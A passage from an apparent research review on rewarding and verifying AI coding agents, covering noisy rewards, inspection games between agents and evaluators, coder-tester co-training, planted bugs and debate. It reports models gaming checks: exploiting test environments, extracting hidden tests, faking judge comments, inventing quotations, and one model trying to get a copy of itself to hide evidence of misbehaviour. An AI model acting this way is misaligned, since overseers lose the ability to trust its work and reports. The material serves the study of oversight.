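Across the studies they surveyed, Gupta and Joshi find that whether the agent can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. This fits the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Errors that follow a pattern but that the agent can't trigger are usually less harmful. For example, weak tests in one programming dataset raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and the agent did not learn to exploit them over 800 steps.

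False approvals can lower a model's success rate more than false alarms do, even when the errors are random. Rad and colleagues compared two error patterns for which the formula gives the same difference of 0.3. The model's success rate on programming tasks reached 20.8% without errors, 16.0% when most errors were false alarms, and 14.6% when most were false approvals.

A judge's accuracy during training is hard to predict from its accuracy beforehand, because the agent's answers change. In one comparison, a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Gupta and Joshi caution that few studies have tracked how a judge's accuracy changes during training.

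The evidence that models tolerate random errors is also weaker than it looks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a standard mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points for accurate rewards, but did little for other model families. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. The experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B learned well despite reversed rewards on 40% of questions used the same test, so prior exposure may have helped there too.

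Occasional access to true labels helps, but perhaps less than a designer would hope. Egashira and colleagues also replaced their flawed checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to get a stalled model learning again. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the phrase that fooled the flawed checker. A 10% spot check can motivate a person who knows about it and plans accordingly, but a model checked perfectly on every tenth step still gets 90% of its rewards from the flawed checker.

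### Measuring a model that cheats

Cheating also makes it difficult to say how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried in June to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Some of the model's solutions exploited faults in the test environment or broke the rules of the task, for example by extracting information about hidden tests. METR detected such behaviour more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how those attempts are treated:

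| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting an attempt that cheated as a failure assumes the model could not do the task honestly, which may be wrong if cheating was merely easier. Counting it as a success assumes, without evidence, that the model could. Discarding these attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, though it may seem more neutral.

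METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. It would be more worried if a later model seemed to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has stopped misbehaving or has only become better at hiding it, because evaluators would need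 deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell the difference.

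## What happens when the AI and its evaluator respond to each other's rewards?

An evaluator's gain from checking depends on how often the agent cheats, and the agent's gain from cheating depends on how often the evaluator checks. So far, we have calculated one of these rates by holding the other fixed. But if both the agent and the evaluator learn, an agent that gets away with broken code may write more of it, and an evaluator that stops finding bugs may stop looking for them.

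### The verifier's dilemma

If every agent does honest work, checking takes effort and finds nothing, so evaluators do best by approving everything without reading it. But then agents can save effort by submitting code that only looks right, and once they do, checking is worthwhile again.

This is known as the verifier's dilemma in research on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain without trusting one another. One computer claims to have carried out a calculation, and others earn rewards for verifying the claim. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, state the dilemma as a theorem with three conditions:

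- The evaluator's report has only two values, such as "success" and "fail".
- Checking honest work always gives the result "success".
- Checking has a cost.

Under these conditions, no reward rule has an equilibrium in which the agent is always honest and the evaluators always check honestly. If the agent is always honest, an evaluator that checks will report "success" every time. An evaluator that reports "success" without checking sends the same reports, so it earns the same reward without the effort of checking. A larger reward for catching a cheat doesn't change this, because the agent never cheats.

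The second condition often fails for code because even an honest AI makes mistakes. An evaluator that checks honest work will therefore sometimes find a bug, and a large enough reward for finding bugs can make honesty the best policy for both the AI and the evaluator. But the reward has to grow as mistakes become rarer, as it did when we held the AI's error rate fixed.

An agent can also cheat just rarely enough that checking isn't worthwhile for the evaluator. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for running AI models on behalf of a blockchain, considers an evaluator that loses C when it checks, earns R for catching a cheat and loses L if a cheat gets through. The evaluator gains from checking only if the probability of cheating is above C/(R + L). If C is 1 point and R and L are both 10, an agent can cheat on just under 5% of its work and never face a check.

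### Planted flags and attention challenges

*It Takes Two* addresses the problem by deliberately breaking the second condition. The system plants "flags" at a known rate, much like sentinel tasks, so that an evaluator has something to find even when nobody cheats. A blockchain has no trusted party to decide which reports are right, so the system rewards each evaluator by comparing its report with others' reports, as in peer prediction.

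Zhao and colleagues prove that suitable rewards exist for two evaluators if two conditions hold. First, evaluators never mistake honest work or a flag for cheating. Second, each possible finding leads to a forecast of what the other evaluator will find, and no forecast is a combination of the others. The reward for honest checking then outweighs the effort, while lazy or false reports lose points on average. This holds as long as the other evaluator is honest and cheating is rare enough.

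For example, suppose 5% of functions contain a flag, a careful evaluator finds it 80% of the time, and the effort of checking a function counts as a loss of 0.15 points. An evaluator that reports no flag earns 0.4 points if the other evaluator agrees and loses 12 if the other reports a flag. An evaluator that reports a flag earns 1 point if the other agrees and loses 1 if not. When the other evaluator is honest, an evaluator that checks carefully earns about 0.16 points per function after subtracting the effort of checking, while one that approves everything without reading it loses about 0.10.

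Two evaluators that both approve everything never disagree, so each earns 0.4 points for no work. Zhao and colleagues design their rules for larger groups to withstand a small share of colluding or malicious evaluators, but the rules don't help if all of them collude. A company that plants its own flags can avoid the problem by recording them and basing the rewards on the record. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses planted flags for a related purpose, to keep evaluators working when they verify that somebody trained a model as claimed.

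Conway and colleagues use an "attention challenge" instead. Each evaluator repeats the agent's calculation, combines the result with its own address, and runs both through a function that turns them into a random-looking number. If the number is below a threshold, the evaluator must respond or pay a penalty. It can't tell whether it has to respond unless it has done the calculation. Checking is therefore worthwhile, however rarely the agent cheats, if

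probability of a challenge × penalty > cost of checking.

In their example, checking costs $0.001, the probability is 0.1% and the penalty is $1. The expected penalty then equals the cost of checking, so the penalty should be slightly more than $1.

This works because only somebody who has done the calculation can know its result. But anyone can write "correct" about the date function without opening the file. The designer could ask for the function's output on randomly chosen dates, but that would only prove that the evaluator had run the function, not that it had considered leap years.

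### Two margins and an equilibrium

Without flags or challenges, we should expect both the AI and its evaluator to be honest some of the time. Economists call such situations inspection games, and Agarwal and colleagues model the AI and its evaluator this way.

In the model, the agent does honest work with probability p_align and otherwise submits code that looks right but doesn't work. The evaluator audits with probability p_audit, and an audit reveals the true label. The agent earns r_A, or a lower reward, r_M, if an audit catches it cheating. Cheating also gives it a benefit Ω, for instance because other parts of its training favor persuasive answers.

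Honest work therefore earns r_A, and cheating earns r_A + Ω − p_audit(r_A − r_M) on average. The agent's margin is the difference between them:

p_audit(r_A − r_M) − Ω.

The agent does better by being honest if this is positive and by cheating if it is negative.

The evaluator earns r_catch for catching a cheat, loses r_fp if it audits correct code, and pays r_audit for every audit. Its margin is what it gains on average by auditing:

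(1 − p_align)r_catch − p_align r_fp − r_audit
= r_catch − r_audit − p_align(r_catch + r_fp).

At the equilibrium, both margins are zero, so neither party can gain by changing its behaviour:

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)
p_audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

Suppose r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.2, r_fp = 0.5, Ω = 0.3 and the penalty gap r_A − r_M = 1. The agent is then honest 53% of the time and the evaluator audits 30% of the time. The table shows the effect of the designer changing one reward. The last column uses the values that Agarwal and colleagues assign to each outcome, counting an audit of correct code as a false alarm.

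| Change | Honest work | Audits | Broken code that gets through | Average value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 |
| Double the penalty gap | 53% | 15% | 40% | 0.07 |
| Double the reward for a catch | 72% | 30% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Halve the cost of an audit | 60% | 30% | 28% | 0.15 |
| Halve the loss from auditing correct code | 64% | 30% | 25% | 0.19 |

Doubling the agent's penalty gap halves auditing and doesn't make the agent any more honest. The larger penalty makes honesty more attractive at first. But as the agent becomes more honest, the evaluator finds less and audits less, until the agent has as much reason to cheat as before. The evaluator is indifferent about auditing only when the agent is honest 53% of the time, a rate that depends only on the evaluator's rewards. More broken code gets through because the agent cheats just as often and is caught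 less often.

For the same reason, the designer can make the agent more honest by giving the evaluator a larger reward for each catch. If each catch earns 2 points, auditing remains worthwhile until the agent is honest 72% of the time. Getting to 95% requires 13.5 points per catch, and 99% requires 69.5. No finite reward gets to 100%, because the evaluator always loses points by auditing a perfectly honest agent, which is the verifier's dilemma again.

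Agarwal and colleagues note that the effect of the penalty is an established result that political scientists call the paradox of penalties. In laboratory experiments with people, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but they also reduced offending by more than the equilibrium predicts. So higher penalties can be useful even when inspectors respond by inspecting less.

The paradox also requires that the evaluator be free to audit less. If the designer fixes the audit rate at 10%, the agent's margin from honesty is 0.1 times the penalty gap, minus 0.3. Any gap above 3 then makes honesty the better choice, and the audit rate won't fall when the agent is honest.

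### Why training may not settle

At an equilibrium, neither party would gain by changing, but training won't necessarily lead there. Suppose the agent is honest 53% of the time and the evaluator audits 40% of the time instead of 30%. The agent's margin is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so training makes it more honest. When it reaches 70%, the evaluator's margin is 0.8 − 0.7 × 1.5 = −0.25, so training makes the evaluator audit less. Once the audit rate drops below 30%, the agent's margin is negative and it starts to cheat more. More cheating then makes auditing worthwhile, and the cycle can begin again.

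Agarwal and colleagues cite results showing that common learning methods can cycle in this way, and that for one large class of these methods, equilibria in which the players randomize can't be stable end points. A model's weights might also be unable to produce the exact probabilities the equilibrium requires.

The designer may not want this equilibrium. The best outcome in the table of values is correct code that nobody flags, so ideally the agent is always honest and the evaluator rarely needs to audit. That is not an equilibrium if cheating has any benefit, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest changing the rewards during training, in the hope of keeping both models near this ideal without letting either adapt fully.

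### When a fallible judge replaces the label

In the model so far, an audit always reveals the truth. But if a bug is hard to find, the best available audit may be a judge that is sometimes wrong, such as another AI or a debate between two AIs. Agarwal and colleagues extend their model to this case.

Let ε be the probability that an honest attempt by the agent produces broken code or a careless attempt produces correct code. Suppose ε is 0.1, and the judge rejects 80% of broken code and 20% of correct code.

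- When the agent is honest, 90% of its code is correct, and the judge rejects 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of it.
- When the agent cheats, 90% of its code is broken, and the judge rejects 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of it.

An audit is therefore only 48 percentage points more likely to penalize a cheating agent than an honest one, compared with 100 points when it reveals the truth. To deter cheating equally well, the evaluator has to raise its audit rate from 0.30 to 0.30/0.48 = 0.625. With a penalty gap of 1, even auditing everything would not deter cheating if the benefit of cheating were above 0.48.

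The evaluator now earns r_catch whenever the judge rejects the code, whether or not the code is broken. If r_catch is above about 2.2 points, the evaluator gains from auditing everything even when the agent is always honest, because the judge will still reject 26% of the code. Constant honesty and constant auditing then form an equilibrium, which was impossible with the true label. However, about 69% of those rejections would be of correct functions, so much of the evaluator's reward would come from the judge's mistakes.

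Predictable errors are a problem here too. If the judge never considers leap years, audits don't deter leap-year errors, however accurate the judge is on average.

### Screening before the judge

The evaluator in this model decides whether to audit without looking at the code, so it is as likely to audit a correct function as a broken one. A useful evaluator would read the code first. Agarwal and colleagues propose a procedure in which the evaluator flags functions as broken, and the judge reviews all of these and a random sample of the rest. Neither the agent nor the evaluator can predict which unflagged functions the judge will review. If the judge rejects an unflagged function, both can lose points.

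Suppose the evaluator flags 70% of broken functions and 10% of correct ones, and the judge reviews a random 10% of the others. The judge then sees 73% of broken functions and 19% of correct ones. With the same error rates as before, the agent's margin is

0.8 × (0.73 × 0.8 − 0.19 × 0.2) − 0.3 = 0.14,

so honesty is the better choice. The judge would have to review only about 24% of an honest agent's functions, compared with 62.5% when the evaluator audits blindly.

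If the evaluator stops flagging anything, only the 10% sample is reviewed, and the penalty gap must be above 6.25 to deter cheating. Random review gives the designer some protection against a lazy evaluator, but much less than a good evaluator would. The designer can also use it to estimate how much broken code the evaluator misses, by the judge's standard, by counting each reviewed function from the unflagged group ten times. Agarwal and colleagues have not worked out the equilibrium of this procedure or tested it in training.

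### An experiment with changing rewards

They tested whether changing the rewards helps when trusted tests supply the true label. The agent and the evaluator both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. For each problem, the agent either wrote a program or declined to answer. The evaluator then read the program and either wrote one test intended to expose a bug or stayed silent.

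In each of 80 training rounds, the agent learned for 75 steps while the evaluator stayed fixed, and then the evaluator learned for 75 steps while the agent stayed fixed. Before each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, which differed in features such as the reward for declining or the penalty for a false alarm. After each round, the controller measured the average value to the designer on separate problems.

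The controller used Thompson sampling. It estimated how well each set of rewards had worked, giving more weight to recent rounds, and added a random amount to each estimate. The random amounts were larger for sets it had tried less. It then chose the set with the highest total, so that it would favor sets that had done well but still try the others.

The table shows the share of all samples in which the agent gave an incorrect answer. "Simple fixed rewards" gave each model 1 point for a right action and 0 otherwise. "Default fixed rewards" used one of the controller's eight reward sets throughout.

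| Training | 200 separate problems | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.619 | 0.853 |
| Rewards chosen by the controller | 0.286 | 0.568 |
| Simple fixed rewards | 0.608 | 0.840 |
| Default fixed rewards | 0.598 | Not given |
| Agent trained without an evaluator | 0.622 | Not given |

This is a large reduction, but most of it seems to come from declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained agent to attempt every problem, it failed on 58% of the separate problems and 85% of LiveCodeBench, about the same as before training. Forcing a model to answer may make its answers worse, so the agent could have improved more than these results show. But it clearly learned which problems to decline, since its forced answers to them failed 86% of the time on the separate problems and 99% on LiveCodeBench.

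Declining can be valuable, but it also has drawbacks. On LiveCodeBench, the agent solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with simple fixed rewards. It also scored lower than the untrained model on the designer's own values. Those values give 0.1 for declining and 0.5 for an incorrect answer that the evaluator catches, so guessing is better for the agent than declining when the evaluator catches more than about 73% of incorrect answers.

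### What happened to the evaluator

With the default fixed rewards, the evaluator stayed silent on 99.7% of programs halfway through training. Agarwal and colleagues see this as the verifier's dilemma in practice, because the agent had become more competent and left the evaluator less to find.

That may be part of the explanation, but bugs were still common: about 60% of the agent's answers to the separate problems were incorrect at the end of training. The evaluator's rewards may be another reason. It earned 1 point for catching a bug, but lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. Staying silent scored 0 when the program was broken and 0.05 when it was correct. A model that is bad at writing tests could easily do best by staying silent, however many bugs there are.

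Under the default rewards, a correct answer earned the agent 1 point, declining earned 0.1, an incorrect answer the evaluator missed earned 0.1, and one it caught lost 1 point. If the evaluator catches half of the incorrect answers, the agent should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 38%. If the evaluator stays silent and catches none, the agent should always answer, since even an incorrect answer earns as much as declining.

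Rewarding the agent for declining doesn't work well without an evaluator either. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the agent alone and gave it 0.1 points for declining, it declined 97.5% of the separate problems and every problem in LiveCodeBench.

It is less clear that the controller made good choices. It used each set of rewards between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. The random amounts it added typically had a size of 0.3 or more, so by the end its choices must have been almost random. The benefit may have come from varying the rewards at all, or from one or two of the eight sets that would have worked well on their own. To find out, we would need to compare the controller with one that chooses at random and with each set held fixed. Agarwal and colleagues compared it only with the default set held fixed.

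In another comparison with about the same amount of training, results improved when the rewards changed half as often and worsened when they changed twice as often. This suggests that the models need time to adapt to each new set of rewards. But this comparison and the main results used only one training run per method, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### Training a coder and a tester together

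Other researchers have trained a model that writes programs together with one that writes tests. These systems mostly keep their reward rules fixed, so the important choice in each is what to reward the tester for.

The obvious choice is to reward a test if correct programs pass it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this encourages trivial tests that almost any program can pass. Their system, CURE, uses one model for both roles. The model writes several programs and several tests for each task, and a set of trusted tests determines which programs are correct. The reward for a new test then depends on how it sorts them:

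- If every correct program passes, the test earns 1 point for each incorrect program that fails.
- If any correct program fails, the test loses 1 point for each incorrect program that passes.

Suppose 10 of 16 date functions are correct and 6 are not. A test that accepts all 10 correct functions and rejects 4 of the incorrect ones earns the tester 4 points. A test that rejects 1 correct function and accepts 2 incorrect ones loses the tester 2 points. The tester earns 0 points by accepting every function or rejecting every function.

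Wang and colleagues derive this rule from the goal of using many tests to choose between programs. They prove that correct programs will almost certainly pass more tests than incorrect ones, given enough tests, if

p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00 > 0.

Here p_u is the share of tests that are correct, p_01 is the chance that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and p_00 is the chance that it passes an incorrect test. If 80% of tests are correct and incorrect programs pass 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the incorrect ones, the left side is 0.48 − 0.02 = 0.46. A higher value means fewer tests are needed. In the paper's experiments, training improved the accuracy of models with 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.3% when they wrote one program, and by 9.0% when they wrote several and used their own tests to choose among them.

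A model that writes both the programs and the tests could raise its own reward by writing easy tests. CURE prevents this by rewarding programs only for passing the trusted tests. But if all 16 programs for a task are correct, every new test earns zero reward, and the tester learns nothing from that task. This is a version of the verifier's dilemma, although the tester stops improving instead of checking less.

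In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the new tests to reward the programs, so they prevent collusion another way, by training a separate coder and tester with opposing rewards. The coder's reward rises when its program passes more tests, and the tester's rises when the program fails. Since the tester can't benefit from the coder's success, it can safely read the program before writing its tests.

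A tester rewarded only for failures could write tests that no program can pass. The system therefore runs each test on a reference solution known to be correct. Half of the tester's reward is the share of its tests that are valid, meaning they run, differ from each other and predict the right output. The other half depends on how many of the valid tests the program fails. If 4 of 5 tests are valid and the program passes half of those, the tester earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 points.

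Both halves of the reward were necessary. Rewarding only validity led to trivial tests, while rewarding only failures made training unstable. Weighting the two equally gave a score of 7.14 on a combined measure of how accurate the tests were and how well they exposed bugs, compared with 3.94 for rewarding failures alone.

The system also keeps a list of tests that the coder has failed and includes them in the coder's reward. This keeps the coder from losing its ability to fix old bugs as it responds to new tests. A coder with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 55.8% on three programming benchmarks without the list and 57.0% with it. Preventing the tester from reading the program lowered the average to 55.0%.

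The advantage over ordinary training is small. The same coder averaged 56.2% when trained with human-written tests. A coder with 7 billion parameters averaged 70.7% with the system and 70.4% with human-written tests. The system is useful mainly because it does about as well without human-written tests. It can also find bugs that such tests miss. In one example, the coder had to find all distinct sets of three numbers that add up to zero. Its program passed the human-written tests but mishandled repeated numbers, and the tester learned to expose this fault with lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

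*RL Tango* (2025) applies joint training to reasoning problems. It alternates between training a model that writes solutions and training one that evaluates each step in words, much like the alternation in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

| System | What the evaluator produces | What it earns reward for | What supplies the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, default rewards | One test, or silence | Exposing a broken program, or staying silent about a correct one | Trusted tests |
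| CURE | Tests based on the task | Separating correct programs from incorrect ones | Trusted tests |
| Code-A1 | Five tests based on the task and the program | Valid tests, and tests that the program fails | A reference solution |
| ExecuCritic | A comment and a verdict | Predicting the test result | Running the program |

The testers in CURE and Code-A1 avoid the lazy side of the verifier's dilemma because they have to write tests for every task. Most versions of these systems also don't deduct anything for effort, except for a version of CURE for models that reason at length, in which longer responses reduce the reward for a useful test. The evaluator in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment could stay silent, and did so under the default rewards.

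All four systems need a trusted source for the label, and any error in that source affects both models. Suppose Code-A1's reference solution for the date function treats 2100 as a leap year. If the tester writes a test that expects the right number of days, the system marks that number as wrong and replaces it with the reference solution's output. The tester loses credit for a valid test, and a coder that handles 2100 correctly fails the altered test.

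## Can correctness that cannot be observed be made checkable?

Training a coder and a tester together still requires trusted tests or a reference solution, and for much of an agent's work nobody has either. A designer can then try to replace "Is this function correct?" with a question that somebody can answer. There are four main ways to do this:

| Method | What becomes observable | Who earns a reward, and for what | What stays hidden |
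|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a fault | Whether the evaluator found that fault | The evaluator, for naming it | Kinds of fault that nobody planted |
| Demand evidence | Whether a test fails or a proof checks | The evaluator for a valid failing test, or the agent for a valid proof | Whether the test or specification is right, and faults without a test |
| Set two systems against each other | Which one convinces a judge | Each system, for winning the judge's vote | Whatever the judge cannot check |
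| Wait for a label or buy one | A later outcome, report or successful challenge | Evaluators for predicting it, or challengers for proving a fault | Faults that never show up and that nobody challenges |

### Planting the fault

Sentinel tasks use planted errors to keep an evaluator working, but planted errors can also teach it what to look for. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted errors to train CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that comments on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT wrote and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also tried to make sure an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

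The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their rankings, and the critic learned to write critiques that this model scored highly. The reward therefore still predicted human opinion, but each contractor knew about at least one real bug in the code. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on its other qualities.

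The skill partly carried over to natural bugs, which contractors had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of this code to human ones 63% of the time, and critics trained without planted bugs did worse on both planted and natural bugs. But the basic version of CriticGPT improved more on planted bugs than on natural ones, and learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A person had also already noticed each natural bug, so the comparison is little evidence about bugs that people miss.

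In a harder experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs for a contest problem was correct, without running either. Critiques from an early model didn't significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues had to generate many programs to find ones that were hard to tell apart, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the ones they kept. An agent trained against a critic also tries many programs and keeps the ones the critic accepts, so this experiment may be a better guide to training than the results on typical bugs.

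In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair software and write a test of its own repair. A program and a second model made altered versions of each repair, and trusted tests confirmed which versions were wrong. The reward for the model's test was the share of wrong versions it caught, plus 0.5 if it caught all of them. The reward fell by 0.5 if the test accepted a wrong repair and by 0.25 if it rejected a correct one.

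This formula favors strict tests. A test that catches four of five wrong versions and accepts a correct repair earns 0.8 points, while a test that rejects everything earns 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. The model didn't learn to exploit this, and accepted more correct repairs after training (80%, up from 72%). But when Mohsin and colleagues also penalized the individual checks that rejected correct repairs, acceptance on another measure rose from 78% to 84%.

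They tested the trained model on wrong repairs from four sources:

| Source of the wrong repairs | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Types of automatic alteration used in training | 91% |
| Other types of automatic alteration | 84% |
| Alterations by a model not used in training | 79% |
| Natural mistakes by other systems | 74% |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of natural mistakes the model rejected from 62% to 74%, so practising on known faults helped. But the model still missed 26% of them, nearly three times its miss rate on familiar alterations. Only 41.7% of the repairs it accepted on the main benchmark were correct, up from 26.8%.

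More realistic planted bugs might narrow the gap. *BugPilot* (2025) compares bugs from several sources and finds that those produced while adding a feature resemble the mix in real repositories. When an agent was instead told to insert bugs, most of them involved inconsistent records or accidental changes to shared data. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), an expert found 27 of 30 planted bugs plausible, and models had the most trouble repairing the bugs that a model judge rated most realistic.

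Training a model to plant bugs can also make the bugs more obvious. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), such training raised the share of valid bugs from 32% to 79%, but the typical usable bug went from breaking one test to breaking five. A bug that breaks five tests may be useful for training an agent to make repairs, but a reviewer would probably notice it.

### What a failing test proves

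The evaluator can also create the evidence itself. Suppose the date function relies on this rule for leap years:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The rule is wrong for 2100, which is divisible by 4 but is not a leap year. Three evaluators each submit a test:

```python
assert days_between("2100-02-28", "2100-03-01") == 1  # Test A
assert days_between("2100-02-28", "2100-03-01") == 2  # Test B
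assert days_between("2024-02-28", "2024-03-01") == 2  # Test C
```

| Test | Faulty function | Correct function |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fails | Passes |
| B | Passes | Fails |
| C | Passes | Passes |

Test A proves that the function is faulty, because 1 is the right answer. Test B contains the same leap-year mistake as the code, so it rejects a correct function and accepts the faulty one. The designer can't tell from a failure alone whether the function or the test is wrong. They have to check the expected answer, but looking up one date in a calendar is much easier than checking the whole function. The designer can therefore reward the evaluator for each failing test whose expected answer a trusted source confirms.

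Mohsin and colleagues used an automatic check that removes some useless tests. It runs each test on the code with and without the repair, and gives no credit if the test passes both times. A search procedure that included this check resolved 52.8% of issues, while eight separate attempts resolved 46.8% and took more than twice as many steps. But the check can't detect when a test's expected answer is wrong. If an agent wrongly changes a correct date function to make 2100 a leap year, Test B fails before the change and passes after it, as a good test should.

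If an evaluator submits no failing test, we can't conclude anything about the function unless we know how often the evaluator finds faults that exist. For example, if 90% of functions are correct and the evaluator finds a failing test for half of the broken ones, then a function for which it finds none has a 0.90/0.95, or about 95%, probability of being correct. But if the evaluator never considers leap years, the lack of a failing test is almost no evidence about whether the function handles the year 2100 correctly.

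Planted faults can be used to estimate the share of faults a test misses. If a test catches all of M randomly chosen faults, then with 95% confidence its miss rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/M). This limit is about 26% for 10 faults and about 5% for 60. It applies only to faults from the same source as the planted ones.

The designer can also reward the agent for any formal proof that a checker accepts. But such a proof shows only that the output meets a specification, which may be flawed, and the checker can have bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows that realistic bugs in automatic checkers for mathematics, code and structured commands let a learning system earn high rewards with wrong answers. The paper recommends testing checkers with many unusual inputs before training, and examining cases where strict and permissive versions of a checker disagree.

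### Two systems and a weaker judge

Some faults are hard to demonstrate with a single test, such as a repair that solves the wrong problem. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a judge weaker than either of them, and each earns a reward for winning. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a judge who can't evaluate an answer directly could still follow an argument about it.

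In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model as both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which then attacks the solution. A weaker model judges the exchange eight times. The generator's reward is the share r of these judgments that accept the solution, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

The critic therefore gains from every rejection, even if the solution is correct. True objections earn it more than invented ones only if the judge finds them more convincing. Suppose the judge alone accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of incorrect ones, so a correct solution earns the generator 0.3 points more on average. If a critic's objections reduce these rates to 80% and 20%, the advantage doubles to 0.6. If the critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of correct and incorrect solutions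 alike, the advantage disappears.

In the experiment, the generator's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap left without one. Without a critic, the generator learned to add fake comments from the judge or the critic to its solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Accuracy then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

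Some of that stability may come from slower training. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the generator, which gave the generator less opportunity to exploit the judge by any step. Slower training wouldn't explain the higher peak.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited their length. It learned to attack correct solutions even when instructed to confirm them, because attacks earned a reward. With an even weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply helped with the weaker judge but not with the standard one.

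They also gave the critic true labels and trained it in two ways. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. If training labels are available, it may therefore be better to train an evaluator on them directly than to train a debater.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without any training. It let a critic agree or disagree with the proposed answer, and compared this setup with "consultancy", in which only the proposer argues. It scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

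| Debater and judge | Task | Change in the judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge alone. The judges also checked less when they had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs can't establish a general rule.

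In this study, further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and the judge gained as much from a single critique, which takes less computation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

Results with people are encouraging but weak. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

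These percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people, which would put the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy at roughly 47% to 68%. Debate seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs, but we can't be confident that it left people more accurate than chance. Weighted voting among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among the model judges in the same study, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. Both models started out far more accurate than the human judges, so they had fewer mistakes for a debate to correct. The contrast in the paper's title may therefore be due as much to what the judges already knew as to how they responded to arguments.

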